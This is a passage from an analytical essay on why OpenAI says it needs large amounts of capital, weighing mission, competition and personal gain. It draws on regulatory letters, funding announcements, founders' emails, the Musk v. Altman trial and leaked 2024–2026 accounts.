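- Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion.
- Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion that year.
- Google had committed $75 billion.

Competitors were also offering researchers high pay, and the cost of compute and data was still rising. Many investors had declined to invest in OpenAI because it couldn't offer them ordinary shares. The lawyers wrote that if OpenAI could not compete, AGI might end up controlled by a few people and companies without a charitable mission.

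This is the argument about the frontier, addressed to a regulator. The letter is good evidence against a simple version of the mission explanation in which rivals don't matter. It doesn't show that the mission is OpenAI's real reason for competing, because a charity regulator could hardly have accepted any other reason.

Some of the letter's details are doubtful. "Far better funded" could fairly describe Meta and Google but not xAI, since OpenAI had announced a $40 billion round in March 2025. The lawyers also wrote that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost billions of dollars to develop, but OpenAI says it had raised only about $1.3 billion by the end of 2019, including cloud credits.

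OpenAI has given two reasons for creating the subsidiary in 2019. In July 2019 and again in December 2024, it said it could not otherwise pay for enough compute. In May 2025, its lawyers added that rivals would otherwise have overtaken it. The later reason may still be true, since the Charter had already said that OpenAI's influence depended on being at the cutting edge of AI. But OpenAI emphasized it most when it had to persuade a regulator that ordinary shares would serve a charity's purpose.

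### Two announcements of one funding round

OpenAI announced its largest funding round at the end of February 2026 and again at the end of March. In February, it presented the money as a response to demand, saying that giving everyone access to its products required "compute, distribution, and capital". It did not name any rival AI company, but it wrote that leadership would depend on who could build infrastructure fast enough and turn it into products. OpenAI said the investment would help it do both and "move faster on our mission". It also reported that the round had raised the value of the Foundation's stake to more than $180 billion.

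In March, OpenAI wrote much more about its position in the market. It said that its revenue was growing four times faster than Alphabet's and Meta's had at a comparable stage, and that ChatGPT had six times the monthly visits of the next largest AI app. This time it did not mention the Foundation or safety.

A word count gives a rough measure of the difference. It covers titles, headings, main text and quotations, but not the website's menus. It leaves out "co-led", which describes SoftBank's part in the round, and "ARR", which stands for annual recurring revenue.

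| Word | February 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Mission" | 1 | 1 |
| "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence" | 1 | 0 |
| "Lead", "leader" or "leadership" | 1 | 3 |
| "Advantage" | 0 | 2 |
| "Revenue" | 0 | 8 |

Mentions of the mission fell from two to one, while mentions of leadership, advantage or revenue rose from one to thirteen. The March post is more than twice as long, but that explains only a small part of the rise.

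The result depends on the choice of words. "Revenue" accounts for eight of the thirteen commercial words in March, and a company can discuss its revenue without thinking of its rivals. Without "revenue", the commercial total rises only from one in February to five in March. Adding "benefit" to the mission words would bring their total to four in February and two in March. Neither change reverses the direction of the result, but the numbers are small. The March post also announced that individuals had invested more than $3 billion through banks, and those readers would naturally want to know about revenue.

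In March, OpenAI equated "commercial scale" with "mission scale," arguing that the fastest way to spread the benefits of AI was to put useful AI in people's hands early. If the mission advances whenever more people use OpenAI's products, then every sale serves both the mission and the business, and nobody could tell from a funding round which one the money was for.

OpenAI also described its business as a "flywheel" in which more compute leads to better models, which lead to better products, which bring in more users and revenue, which pay for more compute. The cycle doesn't include AGI or the mission as a step, and it has no point at which OpenAI would have enough compute.

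### "Universal prosperity"

Less than four weeks later, Altman (2026) explained the spending to the general public in *Our principles*, without mentioning competitors' budgets. He acknowledged that some of OpenAI's behaviour looks "weird", including "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". He attributed this to a belief in "a future of universal prosperity", in which everyone has easy-to-use AI with plenty of compute behind it. In March, OpenAI had called access to compute a "strategic advantage".

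Both reasons can be true, since a company could buy chips to help everyone and also gain an advantage from owning them. OpenAI's reasons for buying compute probably did not change in the 26 days between the two texts. The stated reason more likely changed because one text announced an investment and the other set out principles.

Altman's reason also implies a different kind of cost from the 2019 estimate, one that grows with the number of users and the compute each of them gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI gives a billion people AI that costs $60 a year each to run, for a total of $60 billion a year. If it reaches two billion people and gives each of them twice as much compute, it needs $240 billion. If the price of compute then halves, it still needs $120 billion, twice as much as at the start. Altman wants costs to fall "way down", but cheaper compute may just let OpenAI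 provide more of it. A company that wanted as many customers as possible could have the same budget.

In June, OpenAI (2026) based its public policy agenda on the new principles. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman went further and described competition as useful because it "drives progress", gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. In the Charter, OpenAI had treated competition mainly as a danger near the end of AGI development. If competition helps to protect humanity, OpenAI can present almost any spending on competing as spending on the mission. But Altman and Brockman also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so they do not treat faster progress as always better.

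| Text | Main readers | Reason for needing money | Does the reason refer to rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax form for 2016 | Tax authority and the public | None | No |
| Charter, April 2018 | The public and other researchers | "Substantial resources" for the mission | Not directly, but OpenAI must stay on the cutting edge |
| Microsoft announcement, July 2019 | The public | Compute | No |
| Post on structure, December 2024 | The public and possible investors | The mission costs more than OpenAI had imagined | Yes, their spending shows the cost |
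| Letter, May 2025 | California's attorney general | Remaining able to shape AGI | Yes, it names xAI, Meta and Google |
| Funding post, February 2026 | Customers, partners and investors | Meeting demand | Indirectly, through "leadership" |
| Funding post, March 2026 | Investors and business customers | Continuing to lead | Yes, through comparisons with other companies |
| *Our principles*, April 2026 | The public | Universal prosperity | No |

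In December 2024, OpenAI began citing rivals as a reason it needed money. By then other companies were spending far more on AI than in 2019, and OpenAI had begun to argue for ordinary shares. Either change could explain the new reason, and the texts alone aren't enough to tell which did. *Our principles* doesn't mention rivals' budgets, though OpenAI still faced competition in April 2026. The reason OpenAI gives must therefore depend at least partly on who it is writing for.

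### The tax form, the Charter and the certificate

OpenAI's tax form answer, Charter and certificates of incorporation are separate texts, but critics and journalists often treat a change to one as a change to all of them. The tax form answer is a summary that OpenAI can rewrite every year. The Charter is a public statement of principles. The certificates of incorporation, sometimes called articles of incorporation, are the legal documents that establish OpenAI's nonprofit and its business and state the purpose of each.

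| Text | "Safe" or "safety" | Promise to stop competing |
|---|---|---|
| Tax form for 2024 | Not in the mission statement, but elsewhere in the form | No |
| Charter | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation | Yes, in a rule about safety decisions | No |
| *Our principles* | Yes | No |

OpenAI's removal of "safely" from the tax form has attracted the most criticism. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had also removed the phrase about financial return, and concluded that the company was making profit a higher priority than the safety of its products (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*).

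News coverage made the change look more sudden than it was. OpenAI added the word "safely" in the form for 2022, although earlier forms did mention "safe" AI. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrongly reports that "safely" was in every form before the change. The title also miscounts, since the six wordings amount to five changes. In October 2026 the critics' *OpenAI Report Card* cited Gioino's article for the claim that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission.

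That claim confuses the form's summary of the mission with the mission itself. The sentence in the 2024 form also opens the definition of the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. In April 2025, seven months before Altman signed the form, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted a matching purpose from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation. Elsewhere in the form, OpenAI writes of AI that "safely benefits humanity". Delaware's attorney general, who oversees the nonprofit, describes its mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, according to Delaware News (2025).

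OpenAI's explanation of the wording predates Ebrahim's criticism by about a year. In the December 2024 post, which Gioino quotes, OpenAI said it had rephrased its mission in 2019 and meant to pursue it mainly by trying "to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world". It added that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This supports the view that the sentence was not new. But OpenAI copied only the first half of that statement into the tax form, leaving out the half with the word "safe".

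Ebrahim also argued that it will be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the company accountable for safety if neither organization's mission explicitly refers to it, especially since almost all the directors sit on both boards. This argument does not depend on when the wording changed. Ebrahim acknowledged that OpenAI still discusses safety and that the restructuring included safeguards, one of which answers part of the objection. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This rule has more legal force than one word in a tax form, but somebody still has to decide which matters count as safety.

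Altman left the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project out of *Our principles*, but he did not withdraw the Charter. He wrote only that OpenAI expected to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" at times to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Charter remained on OpenAI's website after his essay appeared, and the agreement with California requires the company to publish it as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, also confused the omission with a withdrawal, concluding from a comparison of the two documents that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

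OpenAI has published the promise, but it would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still stood by the promise, and to describe how it had prepared to keep it.

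## What internal messages and court testimony show

Between 2015 and 2018, OpenAI's founders discussed money in emails that they did not expect regulators or the public to read. That makes the emails better evidence of their motives than OpenAI's announcements, but the founders were still trying to persuade each other. They wrote many of them to Elon Musk, then the largest donor, whose support they wanted to keep. OpenAI published some of the emails in 2024, and others became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets.

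The emails and the trial also suggest a third motive, personal gain. OpenAI's leaders may have wanted a for-profit company partly because shares in it could make them rich. That could help explain why OpenAI turned to profit-seeking investors, but it explains the size of the investment less well, because selling new shares reduces existing shareholders' percentage ownership.

### Google as the first rival

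In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and offer its researchers pay comparable to a successful startup's. Altman made these first two claims of the argument for staying at the frontier seven months before OpenAI's launch and about five years before its first product. The email supports the competitive explanation, but Altman's reason for competing was concern about who would control AI.

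In November 2015, Musk said OpenAI should announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. Donors eventually gave a total of $137 million in cash, including $38 million from Musk by his own account in court (reported in Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026)). Musk proposed the $1 billion figure to impress researchers and the public, and did not base it on an estimate of costs.

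On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, was about to make OpenAI's new staff "massive counteroffers". Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had responded by raising the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Because of a rival, the same people cost 57% more for the same work, which clearly supports the competitive explanation, though the sums were small.

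Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Musk's fear of what his rival would do with AGI would count as high enmity.

If the founders feared falling behind Google before they had anything to sell, competition was part of how they understood the mission. Other OpenAI leaders seem to have shared Musk's fear, so it was probably more than an argument Altman expected Musk to like. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, was certainly calmer, and answered Musk's warning about DeepMind with a list of unsolved research problems. But in September 2017 he and Brockman told Musk that they shared his concern that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote this while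 criticising Musk, so they were unlikely to be flattering him. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, also describe Hassabis as someone OpenAI's leaders constantly feared.

The inference therefore explains why OpenAI competed, but it does not show that competition determined how much money OpenAI needed. Musk was already alarmed about DeepMind in early 2016, when Sutskever still thought large computing clusters mattered less than good ideas. OpenAI's estimates of its needs grew in 2017, after its researchers learned something new about compute.

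### From $150 million a year to billions

In a June 2017 update, Sutskever told Musk that a large cluster had once let a lab run more experiments, but not run a single large experiment quickly. Researchers could now combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, to run one experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could run. OpenAI was already using thousands of processor cores to train an AI to play the video game Dota 2. Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

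A month later Sutskever wrote that OpenAI could probably build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. This supports the version of the mission explanation in which building AGI has a fixed cost. It also shows that OpenAI did not invent its early $10 billion estimate in 2024, when it was arguing for a new structure, although Sutskever's figure was an upper limit and covered only hardware.

In the same email, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. Building AGI requires enough chips, but exclusive access helps only if it also matters that rivals have fewer. His list of things to buy therefore included both mission and competitive reasons for spending.

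| Date | Who gave the figure | Amount | Purpose | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Musk | $1 billion | Commitment to announce at the launch | Competitive |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Up to $18 million | Going from 600 to 5,000 GPUs and running them for a year | Either |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Less than $10 billion | All the hardware for AGI | Mission with a fixed cost |
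| August 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever, as reported to Musk | $200 million to $1 billion | First fundraising by a for-profit company | Either |
| November 2017 | Brockman, in private notes | At most $150 million | OpenAI's needs for 2018 | Either |
| December 2018 | Musk | "Billions per year" | Staying relevant beside DeepMind and Google | Competitive |

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in February 2018, gave both of the figures that clearly depend on rivals' spending. Sutskever and Brockman tied their figures to hardware or a year's budget, although Sutskever also compared OpenAI's chips with Google's, estimating that Google Brain, another of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000 GPUs.

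OpenAI's immediate needs were much smaller than its long-term estimates. In the November 2017 notes, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". On 17 December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". Nine days later, Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google, and said it had to raise billions a year immediately "or forget it".

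Altman may have been too optimistic, since he was reassuring a former donor. But if he was roughly right, OpenAI still had well over a year's money when it set up its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and was raising more for a much larger future plan. The emails don't show whether it would have made the same plan without competition from Google.

### The for-profit company and Tesla

In July 2017, Brockman reported after a meeting that Musk thought a nonprofit "may not be the right one now", and that Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The founders then spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control, and in September he had a public benefit corporation registered for the purpose. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) recounts the talks and adds that Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. That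 statement would be evidence of a motive unrelated to OpenAI's mission, but it comes from his opponents' account of a phone call.

On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever backed away from the proposed structure in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that it could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", contrary to OpenAI's goal. The email supports the mission as an explanation for their refusal, but not for any particular amount of investment.

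They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions. They called this attitude wrong and said it was why they had not objected to Musk's control sooner. People rarely invent embarrassing motives for themselves, so the admission is good evidence that personal gain influenced the talks, though it doesn't show that personal gain was why they wanted capital.

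The two also asked Altman whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Altman said only, in an email to the group, that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until its founders committed to staying, because otherwise he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup".

After the talks failed, the founders looked again at donations. Shivon Zilis, who was a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported that Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Hundreds of millions would have covered the 2018 budget but not $10 billion of hardware. According to Brockman's notes, Musk warned that when donors "see the $10B they're going to run to the hills".

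OpenAI next considered an initial coin offering, a sale of new digital tokens, to raise the $10 billion. Musk agreed at first but then withdrew his support, saying the offering would damage OpenAI's credibility. Altman reported that some of OpenAI's safety researchers were also worried about it. The plan supports the version of the mission explanation in which the mission has a fixed cost, because the target matched OpenAI's own estimate of what it would eventually need.

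Musk preferred to merge OpenAI into Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, argued for this in January 2018. He noted that DeepMind's operating expenses were about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and argued that OpenAI could not raise enough to compete with Google. He wrote that a for-profit OpenAI would attract investment, but that building a product would distract it from research. Tesla could instead serve as its "cash cow". Karpathy also suspected that AGI would require a great deal of compute in any case, but he judged each funding plan by whether it could reach Google's scale, which supports the competitive explanation. As a Tesla employee, he also had a stake in the proposed merger.

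According to OpenAI, merging with Tesla would have given it a $1 billion budget right away, but its team did not want to work there. Brockman and Sutskever had earlier objected that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission. A lab that cared only about keeping up with Google should have found the offer hard to refuse, so the refusal counts against the simplest competitive explanation. But it doesn't establish that the mission was the reason, because in a merger the founders would also have lost their independence and the chance to own a large part of a new company.

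Brockman's reply to Musk on 31 January 2018 is the strongest private statement of the mission explanation. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". That April, OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival.

Brockman also told Musk that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit. Less than three months earlier, he had written in his notes that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. OpenAI replies that Musk knew of this preference, and that Brockman and Sutskever were willing to stay in a nonprofit if it could raise enough money. The notes partly support this, since they rank a well-funded nonprofit second, ahead of quitting to start something else. Still, Brockman spoke more favorably of the nonprofit to Musk than he did in private.

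In March 2018, Zilis told Musk that Altman was working on an investment with returns capped at 50 times the amount invested. Four or five large companies were interested, apparently "just for access reasons". If so, they wanted access to OpenAI's technology more than a share of its profits. Their interest explains why OpenAI could raise money, but not why it needed to.

### Brockman's notes and the testimony on money

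Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in August 2024, arguing that they had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations and enriched themselves. When the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, he was seeking up to $134 billion in damages and a reversal of OpenAI's restructuring.

The best evidence of a personal financial motive came from Brockman's notes. In September 2017, while weighing Musk's terms for the for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026), reporting on the judge's January 2026 order, adds that he thought accepting the terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Local News Matters dates the entry to August, but September fits the negotiations better. OpenAI has said it rejected Musk's terms to defend its mission, but the notes show that Brockman was also thinking about his own wealth.

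During the talks, Brockman and Sutskever proposed that they each receive 11% of the new company, according to Local News Matters. For an 11% stake to be worth $1 billion, the company would have to be worth about $9 billion. Brockman testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion, and he put none of his own money into OpenAI (Newsday). Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, asked Brockman why he had not donated most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit (Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)).

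Brockman replied that his financial interests still came second to the mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Almost any defendant would say this, so his answer adds little. His September 2017 email to Musk is better evidence for him. In it, he and Sutskever said they would give up their shares and personal control to work with Musk, although they were trying to save the partnership at the time.

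Personal gain is also hard to separate from competition for staff. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp", meaning pay. A for-profit company could give employees shares, so the shares that made the founders rich could also help OpenAI match Google's offers.

Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", Fortune (2026) reported. That helps explain why the talks failed, but does not favour any of the three motives for wanting money. Brockman testified that when Musk left, Musk planned to build AGI inside Tesla because he thought the most important thing was to have a "counterweight to Google/Deepmind" (*The Verge*'s coverage, copied in *Open AI’s direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far*). Brockman was describing an opponent's motives, but Musk made the same point in his 2018 emails.

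OpenAI's own lawyers argued that the restructuring was necessary to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported. They had made a similar argument to California's attorney general a year earlier. Competition was a useful defence in both cases because it gave OpenAI a reason to become more commercial other than anyone's wish to get rich.

### What the court decided

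On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk took place before the legal deadlines, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim (The American Bazaar). Musk replied that he did not know of a completed breach until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 (Daily Journal).

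The questions about the deadlines came first on the verdict form, so the jury never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust or unjustly enriched themselves. It also did not decide whether Microsoft had knowingly helped them, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

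Earlier rulings did not settle these questions either. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called some of the emails "highly suggestive" but considered it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had existed (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). In January 2026 she found enough evidence for a trial, a much lower standard than proof. After the verdict she said that substantial evidence supported the jury, but she was referring to its finding on the deadline (Fortune, 2026).

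Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, and called the verdict a precedent for looting charities (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). In November 2026, OpenAI stated on its website that "the court has affirmed" the verdict. This most likely refers to the trial judge's acceptance of it, as there was no sign of an appeal ruling by early December. The outcome supports none of the three motives. The case was about promises to a donor, so even a decision on every claim would not have shown why OpenAI needs so much money.

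### Selected documents and old motives

Both sides chose which messages to show. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's conclusion that he and Sutskever wanted a public benefit corporation. OpenAI published a longer extract in which Sutskever also said he could be happy in a nonprofit. But in its 2024 commentary on "Honest Thoughts", OpenAI quoted the warning about dictatorship and left out the admission about financial return, which appeared only in the full email below. New India Abroad reported that OpenAI has called Musk "a frustrated commercial competitor", but OpenAI and Musk's AI company are rivals, so each has a commercial reason to make the other look greedy.

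Some of the most relevant conversations may have left no written record. In December 2018, less than three months before OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but said he would "prefer not to put either of those in email".

The age of the emails matters even more. Brockman thought OpenAI could need at most $150 million for all of 2018, while its operating loss in the latest quarter was 90 times that. Musk has left, and Google is no longer the only rival OpenAI has to watch. The founders' early fear of Google makes it more believable that today's leaders see competing as part of the mission, but it can't show how much each motive matters to them now. In July 2017, OpenAI had 55 employees and no chatbot, so the emails also can't show how much of the money it needs now is for serving hundreds of millions of users.

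## What the accounts show the money is spent on

OpenAI has not published audited accounts, but the main figures for 2024 and 2025 have leaked. Ed Zitron, a writer and critic of the AI industry, saw the audited statements and published the figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) reports that people familiar with the figures confirmed them to the Financial Times. OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

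| | 2024 | Share of costs | 2025 | Share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | – | $13.07 billion | – |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | 21% | $7.50 billion | 22% |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | 63% | $19.18 billion | 56% |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | 9% | $5.73 billion | 17% |
| Administration | $0.91 billion | 7% | $1.57 billion | 5% |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | – | $20.92 billion | – |

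Cost of revenue is what OpenAI spends to deliver its products, mostly on compute to run its models for users. In both years, OpenAI spent more on research than it took in as revenue. Spending on sales and marketing grew fastest, to five times its 2024 level.

These costs include nearly all of OpenAI's compute, because the company rents it. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent only $46 million on buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. Microsoft is both OpenAI's largest supplier and one of its largest shareholders. Zitron reports that Microsoft accounted for $17.2 billion of OpenAI's expenses in 2025, about half of its operating costs.

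### Why the net loss was so much larger

OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, nearly twice its operating loss. Most of the difference comes from an accounting rule explained in ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026). Before the restructuring, investors held rights that could convert into shares, and OpenAI had to record those rights as a liability. As the company became more valuable, so did the rights, and OpenAI had to count the increase as a loss even though it paid out no money.

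Changes in the value of these rights and of a warrant added $41.55 billion to the operating loss of $20.92 billion. Interest and other small items reduced the total loss to $60.35 billion. The accounts assign $21.82 billion of that loss to other owners of the business and the remaining $38.53 billion to OpenAI itself.

The net loss is therefore a poor measure of need, because it grew as a result of investors valuing the company more highly. The operating loss excludes that revaluation, and the costs behind it are broken down by what OpenAI spent the money on.

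That figure still includes costs that investors did not have to fund in cash. The Financial Times calculated a loss of around $8 billion excluding the revaluation and other non-cash costs, such as staff pay in shares and computing credits from Microsoft. The Next Web calls this an operating loss, but it is much closer to OpenAI's cash burn. That was also about $8 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

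### Larger losses in 2026

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Operating loss without pay in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | – |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | – | $10.1 billion |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $13.5 billion | $10.9 billion |

The first-quarter figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, and most of the others from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). For the third quarter, the Wall Street Journal reported a loss of $10.9 billion and the Financial Times reported $13.5 billion. The two figures are consistent because the Journal's leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

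OpenAI's revenue is growing faster than its losses. It lost $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter, excluding stock-based compensation, and $1.09 in the third.

Cash burn has risen more sharply. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Early in the year, it forecast cash burn of $25 billion and revenue of $30 billion. It now expects revenue of about $35 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). If customers pay at about the time OpenAI records the revenue, it will spend roughly $25 billion more cash than planned.

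Compute probably accounts for much of this. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used in AI.

OpenAI has also made "aggressive price cuts", which helped it regain ground against Anthropic (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026)). A price cut reduces the income from each sale but not its cost, so in the short run it can increase the amount OpenAI needs from investors. This fits the competitive explanation well, although lower prices also widen access. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the extra cash burn the cuts caused.

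OpenAI was raising money in the autumn for later spending, and was not about to run out. It held more than $73 billion in cash and securities after the first quarter, in which it burned $3.7 billion. If it burned $45 billion over the whole year, about $41 billion of that would come in the other three quarters. It would then have about $32 billion at the end of the year, even without new investment.

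### Whether users or research cause the loss

Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said OpenAI's infrastructure spending was necessary to meet insatiable demand. Zitron had long argued that AI companies lose money even on paying customers. If serving users caused OpenAI's losses, every new customer would increase its need for investors.

Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* points out that Zitron's own leak contradicts his claim. OpenAI's revenue exceeded its cost of revenue in both years, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after that cost, rose from 28% to 43%. Some of the cost of free users may be recorded on another line, but even if all of it is, adding it to the cost of revenue leaves the margin positive.

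Without research spending, OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 would have been $1.7 billion instead of $20.9 billion. The large sums from investors went mainly to research. Demand may explain why OpenAI rents so many chips, but customers' payments covered most of the cost of the chips used to serve them.

OpenAI couldn't stop this research and rely on revenue from its existing customers, because they would move to better models. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that in the four months when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, the company had $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion running its models, for a gross profit of $2 billion. In the four months before the launch, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research. At the same rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to earn that back.

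Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short life to competition. If they are right, rivals increase OpenAI's need for capital by making it replace models before they have paid for themselves. The numbers are rough because research cannot be cleanly assigned to individual models. An organisation in a hurry to reach AGI would also replace its models quickly, even if they had not paid for themselves.

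Rivals can also change what researchers work on. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" and moved resources to improving ChatGPT after Gemini did better on benchmarks in late 2025. That fits the competitive explanation, but OpenAI also delayed its planned advertising service at the same time, so some of the money may have come from there rather than from long-term research.

Even research that serves the mission costs more because of competition for staff. OpenAI awarded its employees $6 billion in shares in 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues. That is about $1.5 million for each of the roughly 4,000 people it employed at the end of the year. Rivals' offers probably explain much of this, as they did when OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries in 2015. But paying staff in shares uses no cash, so it does little to explain why OpenAI needs investors' money.

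### Marketing and free users

Sales and marketing is the expense that seems to fit the competitive explanation best. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) attributes the rise in this spending to OpenAI's efforts to maintain its position and win more users. An organisation building AGI for everyone would also have to tell people about its products, but it would have less reason to outspend other developers.

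Much of OpenAI's sales and marketing expense may be the cost of running its models for people who don't pay. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on this in 2025. They think the company records at least some of it under sales and marketing, because free use is its main way of advertising.

Two pieces of evidence support them:

- One press report put sales and marketing at $300 million in 2024, while another implied about $1 billion. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that only the second included free users. The audited figure, which leaked later, was $1.11 billion.
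- OpenAI's internal documents gave a gross margin of 33% for 2025, which implies that running its models cost about $8.8 billion. Cost of revenue was only $7.5 billion, so at least $1.3 billion was probably in another line.

The payments to Microsoft are evidence that sales and marketing included less than $4 billion of compute for free users. Microsoft received about four-fifths of cost of revenue but only $527 million of sales and marketing spending. If the $4 billion figure is right, OpenAI must have rented most of that compute from other companies. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimates a lower figure of $2.9 billion for free use.

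Offering ChatGPT for free fits both explanations, because it spreads the benefits of AI to people who can't or won't pay and builds market share. Only about 50 million of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users subscribe. A company with no mission might still serve the other 850 million, hoping that some would subscribe later or that advertisers would pay to reach them. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertising could bring OpenAI between $2 billion and $15 billion a year without any new users.

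In 2025, OpenAI spent $4 billion on free users, which was about 12% of its costs and less than $5 per user. It spent almost five times as much on research. Giving compute to people who didn't pay was therefore a small part of the budget, although Altman has justified the compute spending by the goal of universal prosperity. The research may make a better free service possible later, but that is still a plan, and the accounts can't yet confirm it.

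### Assigning the costs to the two explanations

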